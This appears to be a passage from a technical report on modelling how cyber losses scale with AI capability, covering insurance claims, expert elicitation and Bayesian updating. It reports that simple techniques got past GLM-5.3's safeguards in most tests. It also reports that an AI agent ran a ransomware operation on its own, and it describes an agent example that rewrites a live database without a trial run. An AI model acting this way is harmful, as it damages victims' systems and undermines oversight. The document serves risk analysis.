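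Adding a time trend to the regression controls for anything that grows steadily, but it also removes most of the information about capability. If the correlation between capability and time is ρ, the trend multiplies the variance of the estimated slope by 1/(1 − ρ²). When ρ is 0.98, this factor is about 25, so the standard error is five times as large. The estimate then depends on the few moments when capability jumped ahead of its trend or fell behind.

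Splitting yearly data into months adds less information than the number of extra data points suggests. Monthly losses tend to resemble those of the month before, since the same criminal groups and software flaws are still around. With a correlation of 0.7 between neighbouring months, 30 monthly figures give only about as much information about a slow trend as five independent ones.

Analysts who try enough versions of the test can also find a slope by chance. Three capability indices and six possible delays make 18 regressions. If these were independent and no real trend existed, there would be a 60% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level. The regressions overlap, so the real chance is lower, but analysts should still choose the index and the delay before looking at the losses.

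### The frontier or what attackers can obtain

Capability measures usually track the best model in the world, but criminals may not be able to use that model because its developer may restrict access, refuse harmful requests or ban their accounts. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without going through its developer, so the best open-weight model is a reasonable minimum for what a competent attacker can obtain.

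Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The estimate comes from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, who found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where the best closed models had stood that much earlier. Other tests give different lags:

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
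|---|---|---|
| Barry | Cyber capability, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cyber capability, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General capability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The cyber figures in the second row come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). For general capability, Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks, while *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. Studies of hacking losses should use a cyber index, because the general measures would put attackers closer to the frontier than they are.

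Using frontier capability instead of attackers' capability makes little difference to the slope if capability rises steadily. Suppose the frontier gains two points a month and attackers are always six months behind. Their capability is then always 12 points lower, which shifts the fitted line sideways without changing its slope. Both measures fit the losses equally well, so the analyst cannot learn from the fit which one matters. But a curve fitted to the wrong measure will be 12 points out when used to predict losses at a given score.

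A change in attackers' lag behind the frontier alters the estimated slope. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, and the midpoint has since fallen from 8 months to 5.5. If the drop took a year, attackers gained 14.5 months' worth of frontier progress in 12 months. A regression on frontier capability would then overstate the effect of each point of attackers' capability by about a fifth.

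Some criminals clearly get at least some help from closed models too, since Anthropic has banned hundreds of accounts that misused Claude. How much help they get depends on the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the difference is large. Two models with the same benchmark score can therefore give attackers very different amounts of help.

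### Resilience's losses over five half-years

The insurer Resilience reports that AI has had its clearest effect so far on social engineering. Social engineering's share of the insurer's losses rose in every half-year from early 2024 to early 2026. The table extends the earlier dollar comparison from the first and last half-years to all five. Its last column is the product of the other four.

| Half-year | Claims per 100 policies | Claims with a loss | Average loss | Social engineering share of losses | Social engineering loss per 100 policies |
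|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 49.6 | 6.3% | $846,000 | 17.7% | $0.47 million |
| Late 2024 | 38.6 | 7.2% | $907,000 | 41.3% | $1.04 million |
| Early 2025 | 33.7 | 7.3% | $784,000 | 46.9% | $0.90 million |
| Late 2025 | 40.5 | 6.3% | $477,000 | 75.2% | $0.92 million |
| Early 2026 | 45.9 | 3.4% | $470,000 | 85.3% | $0.63 million |

The dollar loss more than doubled in late 2024, stayed near that level for a year and then fell by about a third. If capability rose by the same amount each half-year, its correlation would be 0.98 with the social engineering share but only 0.13 with the dollar loss. Regressing the share on capability would therefore produce a steep slope, mostly because other losses fell, especially those from suppliers.

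A linear fit to the logarithm of the dollar loss from social engineering implies growth of about 5% per half-year, with a 95% interval from −28% to +52%. Over the two years between the first and last periods, that interval corresponds to anything from a fall of nearly three-quarters to a fivefold rise. The series therefore gives no evidence that these losses rose with capability, but it does not rule out a steep damage function.

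Claim frequency would have given a different impression, since social engineering claims rose from 5.9 to 10 per 100 policies between early 2024 and early 2026, and from 11.9% to 21.7% of all claims. But Resilience includes misdirected mail, lost records and some insider errors in this count, and none of those led to a loss in any of the five periods. An increase in them would raise the frequency even if AI played no part.

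Rounding in the published inputs could change each dollar figure by only a few per cent. Open claims matter more, because Resilience expects severity for early 2026 to rise as claims mature. Severity for that period would have to rise by 66% to match the peak in late 2024, and even then the 95% interval for the slope would still include zero.

The social engineering category also mixes fraud with ransomware. Resilience classifies losses by how the attack got in and by the harm it did, so a ransom demand that began with a phishing email counts as both social engineering and extortion. In early 2026, extortion accounted for 73% of losses and social engineering for 85%, so at least 58% of all losses were both. Extortion made up only 5.8% of claims, so a few ransom payments could move the whole series.

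The group of insured companies also changed. Resilience received roughly twice as many claims in early 2026 as a year earlier, while claims per policy rose by 36%, which implies that the number of policies grew by nearly half. If the new clients were smaller or better defended, losses per policy could have fallen while the threat to each company grew. Another insurer's portfolio could show a different trend. Coalition, At-Bay and Chubb, for example, published conflicting reports on 2025.

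### How many events a test needs

Even without confounders, an analyst can miss a real change when there are few events. Suppose the analyst compares two periods of equal exposure, before and after a new model, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a doubled event rate at the 5% significance level.

If events are independent, the square root of their number has a standard deviation of about 0.5, whatever the average. The difference between two such square roots has a standard deviation of about 0.71. To reach 80% power, the expected difference has to be 2.8 times as large, or 1.98. With n events expected before and 2n after, the condition is

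√(2n) − √n = 1.98,

which gives n ≈ 23. The analyst therefore needs about 23 events before and 46 after. For a rate that rises by a factor of k, the number needed before is 3.92 / (√k − 1)².

| Rise in the event rate | Events needed before | Events needed after |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 660 | 770 |
| 30% | 200 | 260 |
| 50% | 78 | 117 |
| 100% | 23 | 46 |
| 200% | 7 | 22 |

If criminals used AI in 60 of every 100 successful frauds, and AI raised their success rate by a factor of 1.3, the number of successful frauds would rise by 16%. Detecting an effect this small takes well over a thousand events, so the lack of a visible trend in a small set of records is poor evidence that AI has had no effect.

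Clustered events provide less evidence than the same number of independent events. If each failure at a software supplier leads to five claims, the analyst needs 115 claims before and 230 after, because those claims come from only 23 and 46 failures.

Dollar totals are much noisier than counts. With the lognormal curve fitted earlier to Verizon's claims, detecting a doubling in total losses would take roughly 34 times as many events as detecting a doubling in counts, or about 800 before the doubling and 1,600 after. At Resilience's loss rate in early 2024, an insurer would need around 26,000 policies to see 800 losses of any kind in half a year. It therefore makes sense to test frequency first and estimate severity separately.

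Even enough events to show that the rate rose can't show why it did. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of cyber-attacks in which attackers used or may have used AI, has 27 entries for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. Both yearly increases are clearly statistically significant. But the list counts published reports, and its compilers warn that these reflect what people noticed and wrote up. AI developers and security firms have strong reasons to publish more such cases now than in 2024. The list also doesn't count attempted attacks, so it can't be used to calculate the number of incidents per attempt.

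### Breaches at large financial firms

Mengesha and colleagues asked how many financial firms with at least 1,000 employees suffered data breaches from AI-enabled attacks, and compared the year to October 2024 with the following year. The comparison was inconclusive. Verizon's yearly breach reports, their main source, show one trend for large firms and the opposite trend for the whole sector.

| Size of firm | Year to October 2024 | Year to October 2025 |
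|---|---|---|
| Large | 117 | 50 |
| Small | 162 | 358 |
| Unknown | 648 | 892 |
| Whole sector | 927 | 1,300 |

In a simple comparison of counts, the drop from 117 to 50 is too large to be chance. But Mengesha and colleagues think it mostly reflects noise and changes in which organisations sent Verizon their data. Cases involving firms of unknown size could also easily reverse it. The drop would disappear if 67 of the 892 such cases in the second year, and none in the first, involved large firms. Depending on these cases, the true number could in principle have fallen by more than 90% or risen eightfold.

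No source separates these breaches by whether the attacker used AI. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that virtually all sophisticated attacks on the sector used AI, which leaves no group of attacks without AI for comparison. If AI use was closer to universal in the second year than in the first, AI-enabled breaches could have increased while attacks as a whole did not.

Mengesha and colleagues also lacked data on the number of attempted attacks. They estimated that 1,500 to 2,500 financial firms worldwide are large enough to qualify, but they didn't know how often criminals attack each one. They thought attacks per firm had probably risen but could not say by how much, so they declined to classify the trend. They suggest that government authorities, who receive breach disclosures directly, may have enough data to do better.

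### Harm from less capable systems

A weak relation between harm and capability may also be real. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025), of Georgetown University's research centre CSET, analysed more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database and concluded that the risk of harm had so far correlated only weakly with model capabilities. Many of the cases involved single-purpose systems.

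Two systems that caused harm would score nothing on a modern benchmark for language models. One was an algorithm that Arkansas used to set hours of home care for people with disabilities. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of recipients. The other was voice recognition software that a testing company used to catch cheating in English exams for UK visas. It flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious, human reviewers declared more than half of those tests invalid, and the government began deportations.

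Hoffmann then checked her categories on a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures, including errors and biased output, contributed to 89 of them. A more capable system might have avoided some of these failures. But in misuse, greater capability helps the person doing harm. If better models cut failures from 100 to 70 and raised misuse cases from 100 to 130, a regression of total incidents on capability would show no effect.

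She did not score each system's capability or adjust incident counts for how much each system was used, so her conclusion is not a measured correlation. Specialised systems may account for many cases simply because governments and companies have used them for longer. The cases come from news reports, which miss many incidents, as the comparison with California's collision records showed. The reports also contain little information about dollar losses, and a few attacks with a very capable model could cost more than hundreds of faulty decisions.

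An analyst needs a capability measure for the system that caused the harm, such as its error rate. The best language model's score can't be used for wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, or for cuts to home care, because other systems caused those harms.

### Attacks that have produced no claims

In 2026, AI systems carried out attacks that should concern cyber insurers. Resilience describes JADEPUFFER, a ransomware operation that the security firm Sysdig investigated. An AI agent ran it without a human operator, from reconnaissance to destroying data. When a login failed, the agent found a working fix in 31 seconds. It encrypted 1,342 configuration items with a key that nobody could recover. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's model took more than 17,000 actions to steal credentials and move through the company's systems.

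No claim in Resilience's portfolio from the first half of 2026 showed signs of a fully automated attack or of a software flaw that a frontier model discovered. The losses from software flaws came from ordinary patching errors. Either losses from AI-enabled attacks are delayed and defenders have prevented some of them, or AI adds much less to losses than we would expect from its capabilities.

The dates favour caution about the missing claims:

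| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits access to selected defenders |
| 30 June | Resilience's claims period ends |
| July | Sysdig publishes its account of JADEPUFFER, and OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach |
| 17 September | US government testers publish an assessment of GLM-5.3, by then available to download |
| October | Companies disclose a wave of critical software flaws |

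Fasano and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, from start to finish on its own. Attackers had no comparable open-weight model until GLM-5.3, which came out after Resilience's claims period ended. They then needed time to build tools and choose targets, and victims may take months to notice a breach. Both explanations predict few or no claims of this kind by 30 June, so the absence of such claims is hardly evidence for either.

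Defenders in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted programme, also used the delay to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software with Mythos Preview. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Each fix leaves attackers one fewer flaw to use, but they also learn from disclosures where to look, and customers who have not installed the fix are still vulnerable.

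If an analyst holds patching constant, the slope β measures how much more damage attackers could do as capability rises. Otherwise, β measures the net effect of capability on losses, including any change in patching. An insurer setting next year's premium needs the net effect, which depends on who gets the model first. The same capability could reduce losses if defenders get it five months early and raise them if everyone gets it on the same day.

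Lambert (2026) gives the case for a smaller effect in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He had argued that little seemed to have changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, and that releasing Mythos openly in April would have accelerated cyber incidents without causing a disaster. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. For example, Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit.

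Lambert became nervous about his argument after the October disclosures, though he largely stands by it, and he expects the adjustment to be expensive. He also mentions a suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, but warns that hackers often targeted the industry long before these AI models existed. An analyst could not add that loss to an AI damage function without evidence that the thieves had used AI.

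Surveys can detect some harm sooner than insurance claims can, and they don't depend on victims filing a claim or complaint. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compared Epoch AI and Ipsos polls from June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But if each poll had 1,000 respondents and 10% reported an incident in June, the share would have had to reach about 14% in September for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Polls of individuals also miss attacks on companies, and September was too early to see the full effect of GLM-5.3.

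Delay is a much better explanation for the missing autonomous attacks than for the flat losses from social engineering. The relevant period for autonomous hacking has barely begun, whereas criminals could use language models to write convincing emails throughout the five half-years in Resilience's data, without needing a frontier model. If this had multiplied losses several times over, a rise should probably have appeared by now, unless better payment checks or changes in the portfolio offset it.

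### Designs that could separate the explanations

A better test would compare losses that AI should affect with losses that it should not. Both would be subject to similar changes in reporting and insurance cover, which the comparison could then remove. For attack type j in period t, the analyst could fit

log μ<sub>jt</sub> = α<sub>j</sub> + γ<sub>t</sub> + βh<sub>j</sub>c<sub>t</sub> + log E<sub>jt</sub>,

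where μ is the expected number of claims, α is the usual level for that type, and γ captures anything that changes all types by the same proportion. The term h is 1 if the capability helps with that attack and 0 if it does not. The slope β now comes from the difference between the two kinds of attack, so a general rise in reporting no longer affects it.

Suppose claims for payment fraud by telephone rise from 40 to 88 after voice cloning improves, while claims for forged paper cheques rise from 50 to 55. Telephone claims have grown by a factor of 2.2 and cheque claims by 1.1, so the relative increase is 2.0, with a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 3.4. Using cheque fraud as a comparison makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because chance affects the cheque claims too. Reaching 80% power therefore takes more than twice as many events as a simple comparison over time.

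The matched types must be ones that criminals do not switch between. If gangs gave up forging cheques to clone voices, cheque fraud would fall because of AI, and the ratio would exaggerate the increase in total fraud. Lost laptops avoid this problem, but companies may report them very differently from fraud. An analyst can check a match by seeing whether the two types rose and fell together for several years before the new capability arrived.

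The time between the releases of Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 offers a natural test. From April 2026, selected defenders had a capability that most attackers lacked, and by mid-September both groups had a similar capability. If the capability matters, break-ins through software flaws should stay level or fall between the releases and rise afterward, while losses from misdirected payments should show no such pattern. The rise should also be steeper for software that Glasswing's defenders had not examined.

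That comparison has its own weakness, because Anthropic gave access to defenders of critical software, which attackers probably target more than other software. It also covers only one release. A convincing test would need several releases, each with a date, a cyber score and a record of how easily people could bypass the safeguards. The analyst would also need to fix the expected delay between release and losses in advance, because otherwise a rise in losses in any later quarter could pass as confirmation.

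An incident's date is only a rough guide to which model the attacker used. *AI Hacking Incidents* names the model in 119 of its 289 entries, so an analyst could match those attacks directly to the models' capability scores. This would weaken the correlation between capability and time, because criminals use old and new models in the same month.

Raw incident counts by model would mostly measure each model's popularity, so the analyst also needs the number of malicious users of each model. The developer of a closed model can estimate this number from its logs, although the estimate will miss users who avoid detection.

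Nobody has such logs for an open-weight model running on a criminal's own computer. Records of attacks where the model is identified will therefore over-represent closed models, whose developers can recognise when their own systems are used. Investigators could reduce this bias by preserving malicious code, prompts and any model files they find on seized machines. Insurers could ask for the model's name and version on their claim forms.

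## Combining loss records with expert judgement

Loss records are still too short and noisy to show how losses change as AI becomes more capable. Risk modellers therefore usually rely mostly on the records for a baseline, the yearly loss expected without AI, and ask experts to estimate how far a given level of capability would raise or lower it. The slope of the resulting damage function comes almost entirely from the experts' judgement.

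### How SaferAI's nine cyber models work

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published the most detailed example in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types of cyber-attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. For each type, the expected yearly damage is

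**number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success**

Suppose 200 gangs each attack 50 small companies a year, 4% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The expected damage is $80 million a year. If AI increases the number of gangs by 20%, the attacks per gang by 20%, the cost per success by 10%, and the success rate from 4% to 6%, the expected damage more than doubles to about $190 million, though no factor rises by more than half.

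Murray and colleagues took the baseline values from police and government figures, security companies' reports, news and case studies. One specialist reviewed each model. Data on success rates are sparse because most failed attacks go unreported.

The baseline is meant to describe a world in which attackers' AI could not solve even the easiest test task used later in the model. Murray and colleagues support this by noting that GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks in one of their benchmarks in May 2024. But that is five tasks out of 40, so the baseline may already include a little help from AI.

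In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) expect AI to become part of attackers' operations in ways that outsiders can't easily see. Nobody would then have recent figures for attacks without AI to use as a baseline, so analysts might have to recruit people to attempt the same tasks with and without it.

Murray and colleagues estimated an attack's probability of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or moving through it. For each type of attack, they kept the tactics whose failure would stop it. They then estimated each step's chance of success, assuming the previous step had worked, and multiplied these chances together. With four steps at 50% each, about 6% of attacks succeed. Raising every step to 60% more than doubles that,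 to 13%.

To connect these factors to capability, Murray and colleagues screened more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. They ranked the tasks by difficulty, using the fastest human team's time for Cybench and a language model's rankings for BountyBench. An AI system's level is the hardest task it can solve.

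Experts then estimated each factor, assuming attackers had an AI system that could solve a given benchmark task and all easier ones. For example, they might put the chance of getting into a network at 30% if that task was easy and 45% if it was hard. Repeating this for five tasks gives five points on a curve from benchmark score to damage.

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. They worked on only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. This model has ten factors, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts discussed their reasons in a workshop led by people with strong forecasting records, and then estimated everything again. This is a version of the Delphi method, which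 uses repeated rounds to let experts learn from each other.

A simulation turns each estimate into a probability distribution, draws a value for every factor and multiplies the values together. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of yearly damage. Each draw takes all its values from one expert, which matters when some experts are more pessimistic about every factor. Suppose one expert thinks AI changes nothing and another thinks it doubles all four factors. If each expert is equally likely to be picked, damage is multiplied by either 1 or 16, with a mean of 8.5. Picking an expert at random for each factor would lower the mean to about 5 and make the extremes of 1 and 16 less likely.

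The method still treats the factors as independent for any one expert. Jackson and colleagues note that this assumption is rarely justified, but dropping it adds a lot of work, because ten factors have 45 pairwise correlations to estimate.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and their estimates of these spread further apart as the benchmark task became harder. Their probability estimates were closer together at every difficulty level. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of people who might take up cybercrime has no such limit. The disagreement about damage per attack is still a problem for a damage function, because a few very large losses can dominate the mean.

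An expert's stated confidence was an unreliable guide to how far their best guess was from the group's average. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts further from the average gave wider ranges. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, because the group could also be wrong. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

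For the other models, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. On the ransomware model, where these simulated experts could be compared with the human panel, their probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total damage that the human panel expected could be more than ten times the simulated experts' figure.

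The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. This is weak evidence of accuracy because one model generated all five, so their opinions weren't independent. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though the instructions stated that it could also solve all the easier ones.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a way to test simulated experts on questions with known answers. The researchers asked language models to estimate how often AI agents succeed on security benchmarks, then compared the estimates with published success rates and with simple averages. They also compared the models with human panels, including SaferAI's. The simulated and human experts differed most on quantities such as how many criminals will use a new tool, which a model could still misjudge even if it predicts benchmark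 results well.

### What "seven out of nine" means

With AI as capable as the best systems in late 2025, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine models. It rose most in the model of phishing by amateurs, and fell in the models of government espionage and of ransomware attacks on large companies.

The falls may partly be an artefact of how the mean is calculated. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Murray and colleagues calculate the mean of a quantity as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Suppose the baseline damage per attack ranges from $0.1 million to $20 million, with a most likely value of $1 million. The mean is then about $4 million. If an expert raises the most likely value to $1.2 million but gives a range of $0.5 million to $3 million,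 the mean falls by about two-thirds, to $1.4 million, even though the expert thinks a typical attack has become worse.

A language model supplied nearly all these estimates, so the seven increases are not independent findings. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can help with comparisons, such as which defences to improve first. Even the direction of the change is doubtful in the two models where damage fell.

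### Two benchmarks as a guide to harm

One objection is that two sets of hacking tasks can't predict harm. Neither benchmark tests whether an AI system can persuade an accountant to send money, although the phishing model depends on that ability. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought benchmarks could indicate that a capability exists, but not how likely or how costly its use would be. Insurance claims so far show no clear sign that losses rise with capability.

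Benchmarks also become less useful as AI systems approach the maximum score. By July 2026 the best systems scored about 93% on Cybench, so Anterola and colleagues dropped it when they adapted SaferAI's approach. They relied mainly on a simulated attack on a corporate network and kept BountyBench as a secondary measure. A damage function with Cybench scores on its horizontal axis can barely distinguish better models from current ones, even if the better models could do much more harm.

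Murray and colleagues accept that the benchmarks are imperfect, but they argue that the better alternative, an experiment comparing attackers with and without AI, is expensive and sometimes impossible. For example, nobody can recruit government spies for a trial. An experiment can also test only existing AI systems, whereas experts can estimate what would happen if a future system solved every task.

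This is a good reason to ask experts, but it doesn't show that the benchmarks improve their answers. The human experts' estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench than with Cybench. BountyBench may be more relevant to real attacks, or the five tasks taken from it may cover a wider range of difficulty. A fairer test would give one group of experts the scores and another group only a general description of the AI system, and compare both groups' forecasts with what happened.

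An analyst could also ask experts to estimate total yearly damage directly. Breaking the question into steps shows where people disagree, but SaferAI's models hold defences constant and assume that attackers can get past an AI system's safeguards. An expert who estimates the total can allow for banks tightening their checks after a wave of fraud, though nobody else can see how much the expert allowed for this. A large gap between the two totals would suggest that the step-by-step model has left something out.

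### Borrowed losses for AI agents

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on a company's systems with little supervision. Two 2026 proposals for insuring them combine evidence differently from SaferAI, using non-AI losses as a guide to severity and tests of the agents as a guide to frequency.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) calculate a starting price as severity × probability × exposure, then adjust it for the system, the industry and the risk of many simultaneous claims. For severity, they argue that a chatbot reproducing copyrighted text creates much the same legal bill as an employee doing so. For probability, they would run the agent through realistic tasks and count its failures. They prefer this to claims history because the length of tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, so last year's failure rate comes from a different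 product than the one being insured.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) prices each task from a log of the agent's actions. In their example, an agent repairs some code and then rewrites records in a company's live database without a trial run. A formula scores how irreversible and far-reaching each action is, and converts the scores into a 22.1% chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.

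To check whether their dollar amounts are plausible, Xu and colleagues collected 31 public losses. The smallest is the $812 that Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot misstated a fare policy, and the largest is the $2.3 billion projected cost of the Change Healthcare cyber-attack. They also checked their categories of loss against 10,037 public cyber incidents. They state that they don't use either source to estimate how often agents fail.

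That restraint makes sense. A cyber claim rate measures how often criminals and careless employees cause losses at an insured company. An agent's failures depend on how many actions it takes, what it has permission to do and how reliable it is, and none of these appears in the old claims.

Xu and colleagues report that their method cuts the average pricing error in a simulated portfolio from $17,700 to $569. They measured the error against expected losses calculated from the simulation's own assumptions. The result shows that their prices can recover those assumptions, and they say the figures are not final insurance rates.

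Tests of agents have a different weakness in that they can miss rare failures. If an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without destroying any data, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate, by the rule of three, is still about three per 1,000 tasks. At that rate, a customer who gives it 10,000 tasks a day would see an average of about 30 such failures a day.

Trout and colleagues also want testers to attack each system to find the upper limit of severity. A successful attack proves that a loss of that size is possible, but a failed one is weaker evidence, since real attackers may have more time or better ideas.

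### When a non-AI loss is a fair stand-in

A non-AI loss is a fair stand-in for an AI loss when AI changes the cause of the damage but not the amount. The analyst should ask whether the same thing would be lost, whether somebody would stop the damage as soon, whether the victim could recover as easily, and whether other companies would suffer at the same time.

| AI loss | Possible stand-in | Is it fair? |
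|---|---|---|
| A chatbot copies a protected text | An employee copies it | Yes for one text, but not if the chatbot copies thousands |
| A cloned voice orders a payment | Payment fraud by email | Yes, if the criminals ask for similar sums and banks can recall them as often |
| An agent deletes a database | An administrator deletes it by mistake | Only with similar permissions and backups |
| A faulty model disrupts thousands of companies | A cloud outage | For the cost to each company, but not for the number affected |
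| An AI attacker adapts to the defenders' response | Ordinary ransomware | No, the stand-in is probably too low |

Even a few AI losses can show that a stand-in distribution is a poor match. If the stand-in is right, about half of the AI losses should exceed its median. The chance that at least nine out of ten would do so is about 1%, so that result would be strong evidence that AI losses are larger than the stand-in implies. This comparison requires the AI losses and the stand-in losses to be alike in company size, deductibles and the way losses enter the record.

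### Updating the experts' estimate

As loss records accumulate, an analyst can use them to correct expert estimates. Suppose an insurer wants to know how often an AI agent will destroy a client's data at a cost of more than $1 million. Its experts expect 0.5 such events a year across all clients, but they are unsure. The insurer can represent this belief as a gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 4, which has a mean of 2/4 = 0.5 and a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 1.4 events a year.

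The shape and rate have a convenient meaning. The experts' opinion counts for as much as four years of perfect records containing two events. New records simply add to both numbers. If events arrive independently at a constant rate, and n events enter the record over t years with reporting probability r, Bayes' rule gives

new mean = (2 + n) / (4 + r × t).

At 50% reporting, two years of records count as one fully observed year, so after two years without a recorded event the mean is 2 / (4 + 1) = 0.4. At full reporting, it would be 2 / (4 + 2) ≈ 0.33. The 95% interval at 50% reporting still runs from about 0.05 to 1.1, so the absence of recorded events rules out very little.

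Actuaries describe the same calculation as credibility weighting. The new estimate is a weighted average of the record's rate and the experts' rate:

new mean = Z × n / (r × t) + (1 − Z) × 0.5, where Z = r × t / (4 + r × t).

Z, the credibility of the record, is the weight the record gets in the combined estimate. If half of all events are reported, two years of records give Z = 1/5. The record shows no events and the experts estimate 0.5 a year, so the combined estimate is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 events a year. One recorded event in those two years would have implied a true rate of one a year, after correcting for underreporting, and raised the combined estimate to 0.6. The record and the experts would have equal weight only after eight years of records.

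The weight given to the experts' judgement depends on how sure they claim to be. With a shape of 20 and a rate of 40, their mean is still 0.5, but two fully reported years with no events would lower it only to 0.48. Some of SaferAI's experts gave ranges that poorly matched their distance from the group, so an analyst might reasonably widen a confident panel's distribution before updating it.

The formula can also count the same evidence twice. If the experts already knew that two years had passed without an event, their estimate of 0.5 may already reflect this, and updating on those years would then make the estimate too low. The analyst should ask for the experts' estimate before showing them the record, or update only on later years.

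Older years should count for less if agents are becoming more dangerous. If the true rate doubled between the first year and the second, the first year gives only half as much evidence about the current rate. At 50% reporting, the two empty years would then lower the mean to 0.42 instead of 0.4.

### When the reporting probability is uncertain

So far the analyst has known the reporting probability. Now suppose it is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average is still 50%, but the empty record could mean either that few events happened or that few were recorded, and every empty year makes both explanations more likely.

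| Reporting probability | Mean after 2 empty years | Mean after 10 empty years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Either 10% or 90% | 0.43 | 0.37 |

After ten years with an empty record, an analyst who is sure the reporting probability is 50% would cut the estimate by more than half. An analyst who is unsure of the reporting probability would cut the estimate by about a quarter, and would put the chance of 90% reporting at only 13%. Using the average reporting probability therefore makes an empty record look much more reassuring than it is.

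More years of the same record can't fully separate the two explanations. Asking a random sample of clients about losses they hadn't claimed for could distinguish a 10% reporting rate from a 90% one without waiting a decade, if enough clients had suffered a comparable loss.

### Vary the assumptions

Before anyone uses the estimate, the analyst should vary the uncertain assumptions one at a time and then together. To turn the frequency into dollars, suppose losses above $1 million follow the Pareto curve fitted earlier to Verizon's claims, with no loss above $1 billion. Their mean is about $11 million, so 0.4 events a year gives an expected annual loss of $4.4 million. Suppose also that the insurer has two large data losses in which nobody could establish whether an agent was responsible.

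| Assumption | Range tried | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 100% to 10% | $3.7–5.2 million |
| Attribution | Neither or both disputed losses count | $4.4–8.8 million |
| Largest possible loss | $100 million to $10 billion | $2.4–7.6 million |
| All three | Lowest and highest combinations | $2–18 million |

Varying the reporting probability shows whether an empty or growing record could result from who reports losses. The reporting probability matters least here because the record has little weight. Varying attribution shows whether the answer depends on a few doubtful files, which someone could investigate. The largest possible loss affects the answer about as much as the two doubtful files here, but investigating past claims could not settle it. Changing one assumption at a time would have missed the top of the range, because a low reporting probability gives each disputed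 loss more weight.

A conclusion can hold even when the loss estimate behind it is very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues calculate that access to a highly capable hacking model would have to fall to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public release could cause about $67 billion a year in extra harm, given their baseline of $500 billion for all cybercrime. Baselines from $100 billion to $1 trillion would put the extra harm at about $13 billion to $133 billion and the permitted access at 7.5% to 0.75%. The harm from public release stays above $1 billion throughout this range, but the permitted access varies tenfold. This check varies only the baseline, and the success rates and the effect of restricting access are still assumptions.

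Xu and colleagues re-ran their comparison 500 times, randomly changing loss sizes, review costs and other inputs at the same time. This can reveal a ranking that depends on one convenient number, but not an error larger than the changes they allowed or a type of loss missing from the model.

### Register a prediction and publish the range

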